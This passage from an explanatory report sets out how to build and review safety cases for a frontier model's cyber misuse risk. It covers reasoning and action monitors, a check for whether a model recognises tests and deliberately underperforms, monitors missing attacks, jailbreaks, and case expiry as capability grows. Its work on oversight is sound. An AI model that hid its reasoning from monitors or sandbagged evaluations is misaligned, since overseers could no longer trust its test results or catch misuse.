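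Defenders of the AI work can point out that AISI never presented the template as a complete case, and that the template includes monitoring after release. More fundamentally, they can argue that developers discover a model's abilities after training, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, whereas engineers specify what an engine will do before they build it. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than one for an aircraft relies on test flights. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* partly accepts this point, since it expects many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with AI.

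But before the tests, a developer still decides whether to filter attack material from the training data, whether any reward depends on written reasoning, and which architecture to use. Those choices belong in the case. The York researchers mention that, before development begins, managers should weigh the use of designs that perform better but obscure the model's reasoning. A reviewer who first sees M after it is built can measure that loss of visibility but can't prevent it.

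Engineering practice only partly carries over to misuse, because an attacker, unlike an engine, searches for the weakest point in the checks on it. The York paper notes that safety cases and security cases have mostly been separate fields. M's case therefore needs adaptive red teams as well as the hazard log the paper recommends, which is a running record of dangers and what the developer did about each one.

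British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. With only a reasoning monitor, M's total of 3% already meets the 5% limit, so under a fixed threshold the developer could decline to add the action monitor considered earlier. That monitor misses 20% of successful attacks and would cut the total to between 0.6% and 1.8%. If the British principle applied to M, the developer could leave the monitor out only by showing that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

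### Reviewing Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a cyber chapter with sections on threat models, an assessment against the company's critical capability level, elicitation, independent tests and conclusions. A separate chapter covers misuse safeguards. A reviewer can match this material, and Google's other publications, to the claims a combined case needs.

| Claim | What Google has published | Status |
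|---|---|---|
| The list of pathways is complete | Cyber threat models | Stated, for comparison with an independent list |
| Google knows what Argon can do | Capability assessment, elicitation methods and outside tests | Evidence published, for the reviewer to sample and rerun |
| Unreadable reasoning is rare | Legibility scores, with a warning that Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models | Partly evidenced, since attack tasks need their own scores |
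| Written reasoning reflects the real computation | No systematic coverage, according to Davies and Bearman | Largely missing |
| Safeguards stop misuse | Tests of coverage and of resistance to attack, each with a cyber section | Evidence published, with response times to check |
| Vetted users do only permitted work | Rules and background checks | Stated, with usage logs to check |

The report's chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks has a section on whether Argon recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, but the cyber chapter has no section with that title. The reviewer should find out whether Google ran the same checks on cyber tasks or relied on the CBRN result. The reviewer should also ask for Argon's success rate on bottleneck steps without written reasoning, because general legibility scores cannot show whether Argon needs written reasoning for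 those steps.

The safety case needs a separate claim tree for vetted users. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, partners may carry out work such as authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis only for defence or academic research. Because these users work without the guardrails, Google's guardrail tests provide no evidence about them, so this part of the case depends on Google's vetting and monitoring of its partners.

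The reviewer also has to establish which document supported the decision to release. Barrett and colleagues could not determine whether the published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had influenced its release or was only research. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it reviews a safety case before an external launch if a model has reached a relevant critical level. If Argon reached the critical level for cyber, the reviewer should ask for that safety case as well as the public report.

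### When a case expires

An incapability argument holds only for a limited time because developers are trying to build the skills that would refute it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how quickly it can lapse. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by the time of the report. AISI also measures progress in cyber by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend as well.

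If capability doubles every d months, the time left before it reaches a threshold is

d × log₂(threshold ÷ current capability)

A model at a quarter of the threshold has two doublings left.

| Current capability, as a share of the threshold | Months left if it doubles every 8 months | Months left if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 24 | 14.1 |
| One quarter | 16 | 9.4 |
| One half | 8 | 4.7 |
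| Three quarters | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The 9.4-month figure is optimistic. If poor elicitation hid half of the model's ability, one of the two doublings has already happened, leaving 4.7 months. A three-month review, like the one by Barrett and colleagues, would take up much of that time. Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's own index, and a jump of that size would reduce 9.4 months to 2.4.

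These dates apply to a developer's successive models, since M does not learn new skills while its weights stay the same. They show how long the developer can assume that the next version will still be below the threshold. M's own case can lapse before or after these dates. Better agent software or cheaper computation can raise M's success rate without retraining, and attackers may find new ways round its safeguards.

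Google DeepMind uses an early-warning "alert threshold" to cover the time between regular tests. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a Gemini model stays below this threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next test will stay below the critical level. Whether this is safe depends on how fast capability grows. If tests are six months apart and capability doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the alert threshold can be as high as 59% of the critical level. If capability instead doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 between tests, and the alert threshold has to fall to 41%.

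Gemini 3.1 Pro has already used up that buffer. It had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive's analysis of Google's disclosure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, a model released eight months later, as Argon was, would be expected to be more than three times as capable, so the February finding could not support a claim about Argon.

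### Events that reopen the case

The case needs more than a review date, because something may invalidate it the day after a review. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to state what observation would invalidate it. For M, the developer could attach a list of such events to the claim tree.

| Event | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
| A new version of M, a higher token limit or new tools | All the measured success rates, in 1.2 to 1.4 |
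| Training that rewards or penalises written reasoning | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| A different monitor, or a less capable one to save money | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| A new sales channel, or a promise not to keep a customer's data | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| A published jailbreak | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| Fewer people answering alerts | 1.4.2 |
| A real attack in which M helped, including one that failed | 1.1 and the claim for the route it took |
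| Theft of the weights | The whole case |

The developer should decide in advance what happens to the service while it investigates a serious new defeater. Under Assurance 2.0, such a defeater leaves the top claim unsupported until someone resolves it, but customers may still be using M. For example, a rule that limits M to vetted customers after a universal jailbreak would spare managers from choosing between safety and revenue during an emergency.

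Companies that build products on another developer's model have less control. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the safety case may describe a system that no longer exists. They propose a public or shared registry of each approved version of a case. A regulator could then see what changed and when, and the company could check its product against the version it had tested. A contract requiring notice of updates would also help, because unreported changes would not appear in the registry.

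### What laws and company policies require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to these rules. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model if they have reason to think the report's justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they also agree to provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

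The duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, mainly concern a company's general safety framework. Large developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A yearly review is too slow for an incapability argument with 9.4 months left, so a developer could meet the review requirement while relying on an expired case. The six-month update in the EU code would arrive in time, unless progress jumped again.

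Companies also make commitments in their own policies, which they can rewrite. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on updates and disclosures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April 2026 version introduced "tracked" capability levels, which lead to assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. That version also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. If M's developer adopted both changes, the tracked levels would give it more time to replace an incapability argument, and the higher security standard would make theft of the weights less likely.

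AI companies' safety policies may generally be getting weaker. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found in a 2026 report that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter. The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. A reviewer should therefore record which version of a company's policy the case relies on, and include any change to that policy in the list of events that reopen the case.
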